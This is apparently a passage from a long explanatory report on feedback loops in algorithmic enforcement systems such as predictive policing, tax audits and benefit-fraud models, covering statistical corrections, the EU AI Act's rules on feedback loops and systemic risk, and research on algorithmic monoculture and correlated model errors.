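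The chance of observing an incident isn't always proportional to the number of patrols. Suppose 100 crimes occur in each district, five officers patrol A, one patrols B, and each officer has a 50 per cent chance of noticing any given crime, as in the Baltimore simulation. The police discover about 97 crimes in A and 50 in B. Dividing these counts by the number of officers gives 19 and 50, which makes A look much safer than B. Dividing them by the true chances of discovery, 97 and 50 per cent, gives the correct figure of 100 for each district, but a real force would have to estimate those chances.

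The force must also keep all reported incidents. If residents of each district report 50 incidents on top of the discoveries in the first example, the uncorrected totals are 140 for A and 60 for B. Applying the discards only to discoveries leaves 59 for each. Discarding reports at the same rates would leave 14 for A and 54 for B, a new bias in the opposite direction. The correction therefore requires records that show how each incident came to light.

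Neither discarding nor weighting helps with a district that nobody visits. If the force always sends every patrol to the top-ranked district, A, it discards every incident it discovers there and discovers none in B. A file with 60 incidents from A and 40 from B therefore never changes, and A stays on top. Weighting fails too, because there are no new incidents from B to weight, and the weight would be one divided by zero. Ensign and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing each day's district by a random draw, which isn't how police normally use PredPol.

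When visits are rare but possible, the weighted estimate is right on average but very noisy. The table assumes 1,000 patrols and a true discovery rate of 10 per cent in B.

| Average number of patrols in B | Average discoveries | Weight on each discovery | Typical error in B's estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 2 | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 3.1 points |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 10 points |
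| 1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 32 points |

With one patrol on average, the estimated rate is zero about 90 per cent of the time and at least 100 per cent otherwise. A city with hundreds of grid squares would have many like this. Ensign and colleagues list such small probabilities among the possible difficulties in extending their method.

They also tested the discards on PredPol, filtering the incidents that went in and leaving its formula unchanged. Estimated drug use in the Oakland data would justify sending 56.7 per cent of patrols to the area with 609 recorded incidents and the rest to the area with 379. Without the filter, PredPol's allocation varied wildly between runs and didn't settle at that figure. With the filter, the allocation was still noisy but fluctuated around it.

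### Learning from the places you visit

A force that wants better estimates for neglected districts has to send more patrols there. *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues, 2018) shows that how much of this exploration it needs depends on what it assumes about crime. In the paper's main model, each officer sent to a district catches one offender, as long as any remain. If five officers make three arrests, the force learns that there were three offenders that day, but if they make five, it learns only that there were at least five, which statisticians call censored feedback.

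They define fairness as an offender facing roughly the same chance of arrest in every district. They prove that without assumptions about how offending varies from day to day, no algorithm can guarantee this unless it repeatedly sends each district at least half as many officers as it has residents. This is because two districts can look identical on almost every day and differ only on rare days, when just under half the residents of one are offenders and all the residents of the other are. An algorithm that sends fewer officers than half the population can't tell the two apart. A strict guarantee is therefore impossible if a district has more than twice as many residents as the force has officers, which is true of practically any city.

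The problem is much easier if the number of offenders each day follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent random events, because a single number, the average, then describes each district. One officer is enough to estimate it. If that officer finds an offender on 63 per cent of days, the average is one offender a day, and if on 95 per cent, it is three. Elzayn and colleagues' method starts with equal deployments, then each day uses the best fair allocation according to the latest estimates. If that would leave a district with no officers, the method repeats the previous day's allocation instead. They prove that this nearly greedy method converges to the best fair allocation.

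In Philadelphia's records for 2006 to 2016, daily crime counts roughly followed a Poisson distribution, and the method converged quickly in simulation. But the test treated the recorded crimes as the true ones, and real officers don't catch everyone. If officers instead stopped people at random, this definition of fairness would require patrols in proportion to population, however much crime each district had. Ensign and colleagues want patrols in proportion to crime, so a department has to decide which kind of fairness it wants before judging whether an algorithm has learned the right allocation.

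### Watching places that look safe

Offence rates also change, so an authority can't measure them once and then stop exploring. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, model a place that switches at random between high and low risk, with violations occurring only when risk is high. The authority can't observe the risk directly. Discovering a violation proves that risk is high, and while the authority discovers nothing, its estimated probability of high risk, p, changes at the rate

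ρ_L(1 − p) − ρ_H · p − p(1 − p) · λxy

where ρ_L is the rate at which low risk turns high, ρ_H is the rate at which high risk turns low, λ is how often chances to offend arise, x is the share of those chances that people take, and y is the intensity of monitoring, from 0 to 1. The last term is what the authority learns from finding nothing. If it stops monitoring, that term is zero and p drifts back towards its long-run average.

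Suppose risk is high half the time, and each state lasts a month on average. People commit four violations a month when risk is high and none when it is low. Each violation does one unit of harm, and full monitoring stops them all at a cost of 1.5 units a month. An unmonitored place suffers two units of harm a month on average, so an authority that ignores its data will monitor all the time and lose 1.5 units a month.

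A short-sighted authority uses the data but considers only today's costs. It monitors fully when p is above 37.5 per cent, because the expected harm, 4p, is then more than the monitoring cost of 1.5. When p falls to 37.5 per cent, the authority cuts back, and p hovers there because it can fall further only if monitoring continues. At that point monitoring and not monitoring both cost 1.5, so this authority loses 1.5 a month, the same as one that ignores the data. Che and colleagues prove that in their model, short-sighted use of data never does better in the long run than ignoring the data.

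The best policy continues to monitor when p is below 37.5 per cent, accepting a small loss now to notice when risk rises again. When p reaches a lower cutoff, the authority monitors only partially until it discovers a violation, then returns to full monitoring. This policy beats the others only when violations are neither very rare nor very common, since otherwise the authority should never monitor or always monitor, whatever the recent data. Short-sighted use of data can also have some value when victims or witnesses report violations, because p can then keep falling after the authority stops monitoring.

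Che and colleagues cite New York's inspections of illegally divided dwellings as a success for data analysis. Inspectors had ordered people out of 13 per cent of the buildings they visited, and this rose to more than 70 per cent with the new predictions. The inspectors wasted fewer visits, but the figures don't show how many dangerous buildings they stopped visiting.

Exploration can also deter offences. In the second part of the model, people offend if they expect too little monitoring, and the authority can't commit to monitoring in advance. Suppose an offence brings a gain of 30 and the fine if detected is 100, so a 30 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. Raising the fine to 150 lowers the required chance to 20 per cent. A short-sighted authority that was already deterring some offences would respond by monitoring less, and people would offend as often as before. An authority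 that values information has another reason to monitor, so people offend less, and a higher fine reduces offending further.

This advantage disappears if offenders can see the same history of detections as the authority. They can then work out when the authority is most suspicious and offend less at those times, so exploring no longer helps and all three policies end up with the same loss. A police force would therefore have a reason not to publish a live map of its discoveries, although it could still let an independent auditor examine the data in confidence.

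Che and colleagues suggest that an authority with many places to monitor give each one a priority equal to the highest monitoring cost at which it would still be worth watching. A place's priority tends to fall while inspectors visit and find nothing, and it can rise again while they are elsewhere. A program that ranks places only by past discoveries doesn't adjust priorities this way. However, the results are theoretical and assume the authority knows how often risk changes, which a real agency would have to learn from the same incomplete records.

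### Random audits of tax returns

The IRS's research audits are an established form of exploration. Each year the agency has selected about 15,000 returns at random within groups defined by income and tax credits, although the number has been falling. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the IRS to test whether one set of audits could both recover tax and measure how much tax goes unreported.

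The researchers used the research audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate a small population of taxpayers. Each year, an algorithm chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and received the audit results a year later. The researchers repeated the simulation on 20 subsets of the data.

| How the algorithm chose returns | Tax found | Average error in estimated underreporting | Spread of the error | Audits finding less than $200 |
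|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underreporting | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8 | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest predicted, 10% at random | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5 | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0 | 37.6% |
| Entirely at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7 | 53.1% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling groups returns by predicted underreporting, favours the riskier groups, and picks at random within the chosen group. Every return sampled this way has a known chance of selection, so inverse-probability weighting can remove the bias from the estimate.

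The greedy algorithm, which always audited the highest predictions, found as much money as any other. This suggests that neglecting exploration doesn't always reduce revenue. Henderson and colleagues think the algorithm explored by accident because its predictions were noisy and the returns varied from year to year. They warn that this might not work with a larger population and budget. The algorithm's estimate of underreporting was also badly off. An error of 16.4 per cent in the official $441 billion estimate of the tax gap that they cite would be about $72 billion.

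The estimates from Adaptive Bin Sampling were almost exactly right on average, but they varied so much that a single estimate would typically be further from the truth than the greedy algorithm's. Combining bias and spread gives a typical error of about 31 per cent for Adaptive Bin Sampling, 19 per cent for the greedy algorithm and 10 per cent for the version with some random audits. An agency that needs one good estimate might sensibly prefer this last version. Henderson and colleagues reject it for official statistics because nothing guarantees that its bias will stay small, whereas more audits would reliably reduce the noise in an unbiased method.

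The table leaves out another benefit of the research audits. Without them, the studies of income and race in tax audits could not have compared different targets fairly.

### Who bears the cost

Random audits recover less money than targeted ones, which matters more when auditors are scarce. IRS audits collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal year 2025 as the agency lost thousands of staff, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* (2026).

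Random checks also burden people who have done nothing wrong. In the simulation by Henderson and colleagues, about 319 of 600 entirely random audits would yield less than $200 each, compared with 219 under the greedy algorithm. Making a tenth of the greedy algorithm's audits random raises its figure only to about 230. Research audits are unusually burdensome because they check nearly every line of a return. Taxpayers may feel that an audit that finds nothing is unfair, and Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that it can make them less compliant afterwards.

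The number of random checks an agency needs depends on how detailed its estimates must be. Under US guidance from 2018, agencies were to estimate improper payment rates to within 3 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate is 10 per cent, that takes about 384 random checks. An agency would need nearly 7,700 to estimate the rate as accurately in each of 20 districts.

There is still a good ethical case for making some checks at random. Random selection singles nobody out for their postcode or how well they speak the language, and the people it inconveniences help protect others whom the model would otherwise keep targeting by mistake. The case is stronger when the check is mild. A patrol car can drive down a randomly chosen street without bothering anyone, but a random search of a person or home is a serious intrusion, and in many countries police need grounds for suspicion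 first. When police use random checks, they should therefore mostly select places rather than people. Benefit agencies could start with a document check and visit homes only when it finds a problem.

### Penalties for unequal patrols

Some researchers change the model's objective instead of its data. The Indianapolis study by PredPol's founders and others, Mohler, Raje and colleagues, in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, added a fairness penalty to a PredPol-style model. Training normally looks for the settings that make the recorded crimes most probable, by maximising their log-likelihood L. The researchers maximised

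L − χ · Σ (pₘ − pₙ)²

instead, where pₘ and pₙ are the amounts of patrol per resident received by two racial groups, the sum covers every pair of groups, and χ sets the strength of the penalty.

They trained both versions on crimes from 2012 and tested them on 2013, with each version flagging 50 squares a day for each of four offences. The penalty made patrol per resident nearly equal for white, Black and Hispanic people, except that for burglary and aggravated assault, Black and Hispanic residents still received 20 to 35 per cent more than white residents. The penalty also reduced accuracy. On an index where 1 means no better than chance, the ordinary model scored 30 to 250 per cent higher than the penalised one, although the penalised model scored between 6 and just over 15.

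The index measures how well a model predicts recorded crime, so some of the lost accuracy could reflect bias that the penalty removed, or a loss of protection that people needed. If one group actually suffers twice as many burglaries per resident, equal patrol per resident gives it half as much patrol per burglary. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities but don't try to distinguish between them. The penalty also uses only group totals, so a force could satisfy it and still send every patrol to the same few streets.

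### Simulation before deployment

A fairness rule that works at first can also have bad effects later. In a simulation of bank lending in *FairSense*, a rule designed to give two racial groups equal opportunity led to more inequality over time than maximising the bank's profit did. Defaulting lowers a borrower's credit score, so lending to people who can't repay may leave them worse off.

The FairSense tool lets developers look for such effects before they deploy a system. They describe the system and its surroundings, list the settings they are unsure about, and simulate the feedback loop many times with different combinations of those settings. A regression estimates which settings affect long-term fairness most. In the policing example, the researchers ran 2,304 simulations across 105 combinations. They measured unfairness as the average percentage difference between districts in their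 relative number of predicted hot spots. This difference rose from 0.7 per cent at the start to 21.5 per cent at the end.

The chance of discovering a crime outside the hot spots explained 69 per cent of the variation in long-term unfairness, compared with about 5 per cent for the chance of discovering one inside them. A department with limited time should therefore find out what it is missing outside the hot spots before it refines its predictions inside them. The fairest settings led to fewer discovered crimes overall, so a department may have to give up some detections to be fairer.

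The researchers did not check the policing simulation against a real city. They point out that its results agree with those of Ensign and colleagues, but both studies assume that patrols lead to more recorded crime and prevent none, so the agreement is weak evidence. A simulation like this is better for deciding what to measure than for predicting how unfair a system will become. Testing every system this way would also be a lot of work for an agency like the IRS, which has hundreds of uses for AI, according to Cohn.

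### Matching the remedy to the fault

Reweighting and exploration correct selective observation, where the records cover some places or people much better than others. They don't correct biased recording, a biased reward or biased reviewers. For example, the planner chose the shopping street over the nightlife district even though it had already explored both places perfectly.

Random sampling doesn't correct biased reviewers either. Suppose a platform picks 1,000 posts at random in each of two dialects, and 100 posts in each dialect break the rules. If its reviewers catch all of those but wrongly remove 10 per cent of the harmless posts in the first dialect and 2 per cent in the second, the platform records 190 violations in the first and 118 in the second. A larger sample would only measure this false difference more precisely.

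The table leaves out fairness penalties, which can offset the effects of a fault without correcting its cause, and simulation, which can help to find a fault but doesn't repair it.

| Remedy | Selective observation | Biased recording | Biased reward | Biased reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding or reweighting discoveries | Yes, if every place has a known chance of a visit | No | No | No |
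| Exploration and random checks | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent measurement, such as victim surveys or observers who ride along | Partly, for the offences it covers | Yes, if it is accurate | No | No |
| Changing what the system maximises | No | No | Yes, if the new target is closer to the real goal | No |
| Hiding the system's recommendation from reviewers | No | No | No | Partly: it stops deference, but not the reviewers' own bias |
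| Recruiting reviewers who know the dialect or community | No | No | No | Partly, if they make fewer one-sided mistakes |

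## What "systemic risk" means and how the law treats feedback loops

A single police force or agency can apply the remedies described so far to its own system. Governments also worry about faults that affect many organisations at once through a shared cause, or that spread from one to another. This is usually called systemic risk, meaning the risk of harm to a whole system beyond the sum of separate failures.

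The term "systemic risk" is most familiar from finance, where regulators use it for the danger that trouble at some institutions will disable the financial system and damage the wider economy. One source of this risk is shared exposure. If many banks own the same kind of mortgage, a fall in house prices hurts them all at once, even if they have never dealt with one another. Another source is contagion, which spreads through the links between banks. A failed bank can't repay the banks that lent to it, and when it sells its assets in a hurry, their price falls for everyone else who owns them.

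The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the term much more narrowly, applying it only to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. The definition reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu limits systemic risks to those specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives harmful discrimination at scale as an example. Rotterdam's 500 decision trees could never pose a systemic risk in this sense, however many people they affected. But if dozens of agencies built their fraud tools on the same leading language model, a bias in that model might count as one.

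In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a sudden AI catastrophe with a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken institutions until a further shock brings them down. Biased audits are a much smaller harm than the collapse of civilisation, which is her subject, but a feedback loop can also cause damage in steps too small for anyone to notice.

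Together, these uses suggest five tests: how many people the harm reaches (scale), whether failures happen together (correlation), whether one failure causes others (spread), whether the harm is hard to see, and whether it is hard to reverse. Scale alone shows only that a harm is widespread. A thousand inspectors who each make a different mistake can hurt many people, but their mistakes have no common cause and don't lead to one another.

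### One city, fifty cities, one country

| Test | One city's biased patrol model | Fifty cities using the same model | One national benefits model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | One city | Millions of residents | Every claimant in the country |
| Correlation | No other city shares the fault | High if the fault is in the product, lower if it is in local records | Every local office shares the fault |
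| Spread | Possible, if courts use the arrest records | Also possible between cities, if the supplier pools their data | Possible, if other agencies act on its fraud flags |
| Low visibility | Yes, without crime surveys | Yes, and cities that compare results may take a shared bias for normal | Yes, without random checks |
| Difficulty of reversal | The city can drop the model but still has its records | One update could reach every city, but each still has its records | The agency can drop the model but can't easily undo the hardship |

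Anyone who calls a risk systemic has to say which system they mean. A biased patrol model in one city can do serious and lasting harm there without threatening policing anywhere else. But if the city's courts use a model trained on its arrest records to predict reoffending, people from heavily patrolled streets will get worse scores, and the bias will have spread from the police to the courts.

Systemic risk can change greatly while the average harm stays the same. Suppose fifty cities each buy different software, and each product has an independent 10 per cent chance of a serious bias. On average five cities are affected, and the chance that 20 or more are is about one in 40 million. If all fifty buy one product with the same chance of bias, the average is still five, but there is a 10 per cent chance that every city is affected. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the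 AI Act's definitions, describes risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm. A regulator who simply multiplied the two would get five cities in both cases and miss the difference in systemic risk.

Cities that buy the same software don't always share the same fault. PredPol calculated each city's predictions from that city's own records. If offending were equal everywhere and only early luck differed, the program would send patrols to different kinds of district in different cities. The cities would share only the formula and the practice of patrolling the top-ranked boxes. The Markup found a similar racial pattern in most of the places it studied, but those places may have had similar policing histories as well as the same supplier. If those histories caused the pattern, switching suppliers won't help.

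A fault in a national benefits model affects every office that uses it. According to the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), algorithms used by the Dutch tax authorities wrongly labelled around 26,000 parents as having committed childcare benefit fraud. The agency is more confident about the algorithms' role than the evidence on the risk model allows. Even if the model had caused every accusation, the number would show widespread harm, not systemic risk. Calling it systemic would require evidence of further effects, for example that other agencies also treated the parents as fraudsters or that families stopped claiming benefits they were entitled to.

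The AI Act separately defines "widespread infringement", which, according to the law firm CMS, can include unlawful conduct that harms people in at least two other member states. A benefits model could harm every claimant in the Netherlands without meeting either this definition or the Act's definition of systemic risk.

### The Fundamental Rights Agency's simulation

While the EU was negotiating the AI Act, the Fundamental Rights Agency used artificial crime data to run two simulations of policing. It assumed that patrols made the police five times as likely to detect a crime but did not deter anyone.

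The first simulation had two districts with equal crime, where 20 per cent of patrols initially went to one and 80 per cent to the other. When the police assigned patrols in proportion to past records, the split stayed at 20 and 80, as in the equal-rate urn. When naive Bayes, a simple machine-learning model, assigned them, all patrols were going to one district after about 40 weeks. The model also sent every patrol to a single district when the initial split was equal. Each district received all the patrols in five of the ten runs, and this took from 75 weeks to more than 400.

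The agency blames machine learning's tendency to overreact to small differences in training data. That is probably right for this model, but a rule of always patrolling the top-ranked district has the same effect without machine learning.

As in the urn model, equal reporting from both districts weakened the feedback loop. When reporting rates differed by more than a factor of two and true crime rates were nearly equal, most patrols went to the district with less crime. This could also happen without any reports if officers could see crime more easily in the district with less of it.

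The second simulation used an earthquake-style model like PredPol's, with 25 districts and most of the police going to a fixed number of hot spots. Crime was equal everywhere, but the historical records showed 50 per cent more in five districts. After a simulated year, the predictions for those five had risen and those for the others had fallen, and the pattern largely held through the second year. A loop also formed when the historical records were accurate and some districts really did have more crime, and the model exaggerated the real differences.

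This result limits how much a police force can achieve by cleaning up old records. The agency found that efforts with a single focus, such as removing bias from historical data, were not very effective. It had some success with regularisation, a mathematical restriction that stops a model from making extreme predictions. It also recommends Ensign and colleagues' method of discarding discoveries, and increasing crime reporting, especially in districts where few victims come forward. A publicity campaign alone would not achieve that increase, since in one of the agency's surveys 25 per cent of people who hadn't reported a burglary expected the police to do nothing about it.

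The agency writes that the main danger of runaway loops "has systemic causes", namely differences in how visible crimes are and how often people report them. "Systemic" here means that the causes are built into the way crime enters the records, so even a loop that only ever affects one city can have systemic causes.

The simulations were fully automatic, and the agency acknowledged that real officers would question some predictions. It nevertheless asked EU legislators to require companies that supply high-risk algorithms and organisations that use them to assess the algorithms regularly, before and after deployment. It also wanted a clear legal basis, with safeguards, for collecting data on traits such as ethnic origin, so that organisations can check their systems for discrimination.

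### What the AI Act requires

The final Act's rule on feedback loops, Article 15(4), is stricter than the draft the agency commented on. The draft required only that developers address biased outputs caused by feedback loops with suitable measures. The European Commission's *Article 15* adds a duty to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The rule applies to high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after a supplier has sold them or an organisation has started using them.

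The list of high-risk uses, Annex III of the Act, leaves out several of the systems most prone to feedback. It covers AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits or to reclaim them, so a model like Rotterdam's would probably count. In policing, it covers systems that assess people. The Fundamental Rights Agency noted that the draft didn't cover software that predicts where crime will happen, and the final list doesn't name such software either. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, keeps the administrative work of tax authorities out of the law enforcement category, so a model that selects cases for ordinary tax audits is probably not high-risk. The European Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

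None of the high-risk requirements apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national supervisors weren't ready, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefit agency could therefore launch a model in November 2027 and retrain it on its own results in 2028 and 2029 before it had to comply, provided that retraining doesn't count as a significant change in design.

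It is also unclear whether Article 15(4) covers a system like Rotterdam's, which the city retrained once a year. On a narrow reading, such a model doesn't continue to learn, because it stays the same between retrainings. The Act's definition of an AI system supports this reading, since "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" implies that some systems don't. On a broader reading, the system includes the yearly retraining, so it does continue to learn. The Fundamental Rights Agency takes this view of the technology, counting models retrained in batches among those that keep learning. The distinction makes no difference to the people being investigated, because the results of past checks influence future ones either way.

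Other parts of the Act narrow this gap. Article 10 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. This applies whether or not the model learns while in use. Article 15(1) requires consistent accuracy and robustness throughout a system's lifecycle. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) list feedback loops among the causes of the data changes that robust systems must withstand, but note that the Act defines neither "lifecycle" nor "consistent". A model could also be consistently accurate when measured against records that its own earlier decisions had distorted.

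Suppliers must monitor their systems after sale, partly to catch problems in those that keep learning. However, the European Commission's *Recital 155* states that this monitoring should not cover sensitive operational data held by law enforcement authorities. Patrol logs, which a supplier would need to detect a feedback loop, could easily fall into that category.

The 2026 amendments partly meet the agency's request on sensitive data. The new Article 4a lets organisations that use AI process data on traits such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It mentions cases in which outputs influence future inputs, but it doesn't oblige those organisations to look for bias.

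Article 5(1)(d), in force since February 2025, bans using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Recital 42 lists nationality, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of characteristics that can't justify such a prediction by themselves. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* emphasises that the word "solely" makes the ban narrow. The ban doesn't cover maps of predicted burglaries, and it exempts tools that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. A biased arrest record might well pass as such a fact.

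Neither Article 15(4) nor Article 5 depends on the AI Act's category of systemic risk. The Digital Services Act uses the same term with a different meaning. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks from their services, including the effects of their moderation systems on fundamental rights. This duty applies to Meta when it automates moderation, but not to a national benefit agency.

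### The United States and Britain

Neither the United States nor Britain has a general national rule on feedback loops like Article 15(4). A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. The memorandum covers the IRS but not city police departments that buy patrol software, which are subject to state and local rules that vary widely. Santa Cruz, California, an early PredPol customer, banned predictive policing in 2020.

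British government departments must publish descriptions of certain algorithms they use, which helps outsiders spot feedback loops but doesn't require anyone to fix them. The Equality Act 2010 goes further by requiring public bodies to consider how their actions affect people of different races and sexes. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check whether its facial recognition software was biased. The duty lasts as long as a force uses a system, even if the developers retrain it, but enforcement may depend on someone outside the force learning enough to bring a case.

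## The case for and against calling the drift a systemic risk

Laws like the AI Act and the Equality Act mostly deal with one organisation's system at a time. The argument that there is a systemic risk concerns drift across many of them. Drift is the growing gap, over rounds of retraining, between where enforcement goes and where true offence rates would justify sending it. Pieced together from the literature, the argument has five premises:

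1. Many authorities and platforms use learned enforcement systems, and these systems learn from their own results.
2. The resulting bias compounds instead of settling.
3. Systems in different organisations make the same errors, because they share suppliers, models or data.
4. The drift is hard to see, because new records seem to confirm the predictions.
5. The drift is hard to reverse.

Compounding bias would produce many separate local problems if agencies did not share the same errors. Shared errors would make those problems occur at the same time, and the problems would have time to grow because they are hard to see and slow to reverse. The argument for calling this a systemic risk doesn't require one agency's failure to cause another's.

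### Wide use and self-training

Amnesty International's *Automated Racism* (2025) found that at least 33 UK police forces, almost three-quarters of the total, had used predictive tools. All but one had used location-based tools. French tax audits and Meta's moderation also rely on learned enforcement systems, so there is little doubt that such systems are widespread.

It is harder to show that these systems learn from their own results. According to Computer Weekly, the Amnesty report describes a feedback loop in which predictions lead to further over-policing of the same groups and areas. But a police force can use a tool without creating a feedback loop, because officers may ignore the predictions or the tool may learn mainly from calls by the public. Rotterdam's yearly retraining on its own investigations is unusually well documented. For most systems, outsiders don't know where the training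 examples came from.

R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* reports that standalone predictive policing has largely receded in the United States, although suppliers now include prediction in larger products sold as "data fusion" or "real-time intelligence".

### Compound interest or a ceiling

Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society*, compare bias to compound interest. In their toy model, each new generation of models multiplies bias by β. They expect β to be above 1, because researchers have found models that are more biased than their training data. If β were 1.1, a bias would double in just over seven generations and be almost seven times as large after 20.

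A comparison between a model and its training data covers only one round, though, and the next round may add much less bias. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiment with photographs, the first model added far more bias than all the later rounds of feedback together. Enforcement systems also have factors that limit drift, including reports from victims, limited staff and deterrence.

Bohdal and colleagues could reply that a bias can do serious damage without growing forever. It might settle far above a fair level and stay there, and a police force that sends every patrol to the top-ranked district can lock in its first choice. Both points are right, but they support only the weaker premise that bias persists and sometimes grows. Persistent bias is a good reason to correct a system, although it doesn't show that the danger is accelerating.

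### Monoculture

The correlation premise has the largest literature. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that algorithmic monoculture can do harm without any such disaster, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the judgements it replaces.

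In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates either by its own judgement or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. Suppose one of ten candidates is outstanding. A firm's own judgement ranks that person first 60 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 75 per cent of the time. When either is wrong, the person is equally likely to be in any of the other nine places. If both firms rely on their own judgement, one of them hires the outstanding candidate 84 per cent of the time. If both use the algorithm, this falls to 78 per cent, because the second firm doesn't reassess the people the first one passed over. Yet each firm is more likely to hire the outstanding candidate if it uses the algorithm, whatever the other does.

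The loss is larger in enforcement, because two agencies can both check the same business. Suppose they are looking for the one dangerous restaurant among ten, with the same accuracy as before. They find it 84 per cent of the time if they judge separately, but only 75 per cent if they share the algorithm, because both then go to the same address.

Systems that share only some of their parts can also make the same mistakes. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) trained sets of models on census and credit data, with each model in a set predicting something different, such as employment or health insurance. The models in some sets all learned from the same people's records, while in other sets each model learned from different people's. The researchers compared the number of people whom every model in a set got wrong with the number expected if the errors were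 independent. Models with the same training data generally failed the same people more often, although their overall accuracy was almost identical.

The effect was small for racial groups and stronger for individuals. An agency that checks only group averages could therefore miss someone whom every system wrongly flags. The evidence was mixed for foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. In a test on celebrity photographs, models built on a shared foundation model were less likely to fail on the same faces than models trained from scratch.

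*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) found shared failures in commercial products. On one set of spoken commands, systems from Microsoft, IBM and Google failed on 22, 26 and 47 per cent of the recordings respectively. All three failed on 12.9 per cent, compared with the 2.7 per cent expected if their errors had been independent. Ordinary product improvements did little to reduce these shared failures. Across all the datasets, when one company's system improved, only 10 per cent of the gain came on cases where every rival had failed, although such cases made up 27 per cent of those it could have corrected.

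Language models may make this worse if agencies build fraud or moderation tools on them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected by chance. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, though some answers may have appeared in the training data. Changing suppliers may therefore offer less protection than it seems to.

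### How much agreement is too much

Some of this agreement could arise because some questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the data Kim and colleagues used, allowing for the difficulty of each question. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

But that correction can also hide a real monoculture. Jo and colleagues found hardly any excess agreement when they compared only OpenAI's models, but it appeared as they added other companies' models. If every model in a sample has the same blind spot, the correction counts the questions it affects as difficult, so a monoculture is hardest to measure when it covers the whole sample.

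The dispute matters for deciding what to blame, but less for the people involved. If three agencies wrongly investigate a claimant, it doesn't help her that the reason was a confusing file. Toups and colleagues also point out that a case can be hard for one kind of judge and easy for another. They easily labelled the pictures of faces that all the commercial systems got wrong.

### Hiring is a poor guide to enforcement

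The most careful defence of monoculture is Hedden and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). They answer the worry that a shared algorithm will shut some people out of work altogether by pointing out that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Whether a shared algorithm is more likely to exclude a whole racial group depends on what one assumes about the algorithms. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss from monoculture in its model of a hiring market, and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

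Neither result carries over easily to enforcement. A person can hold only one full-time job, so the second firm has to choose someone else, but ten agencies can all investigate the same person. Suppose each agency investigates 100 people out of 10,000. If they share a ranking, they all investigate the same 100 people. If their rankings are independent, they investigate about 956 people, all but about 40 of them only once. The total number of investigations is the same, but under the shared ranking, one mistake about a person leads to ten investigations.

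Hedden and Raghavan recognise that their argument depends on this feature of hiring. They give film awards as a contrast, since every jury can honour the same actor, and they leave criminal justice to future work. They also expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates its rivals overlook. Tax offices and benefit agencies have no such rivals, so an office that keeps auditing the wrong people won't lose business to a better one.

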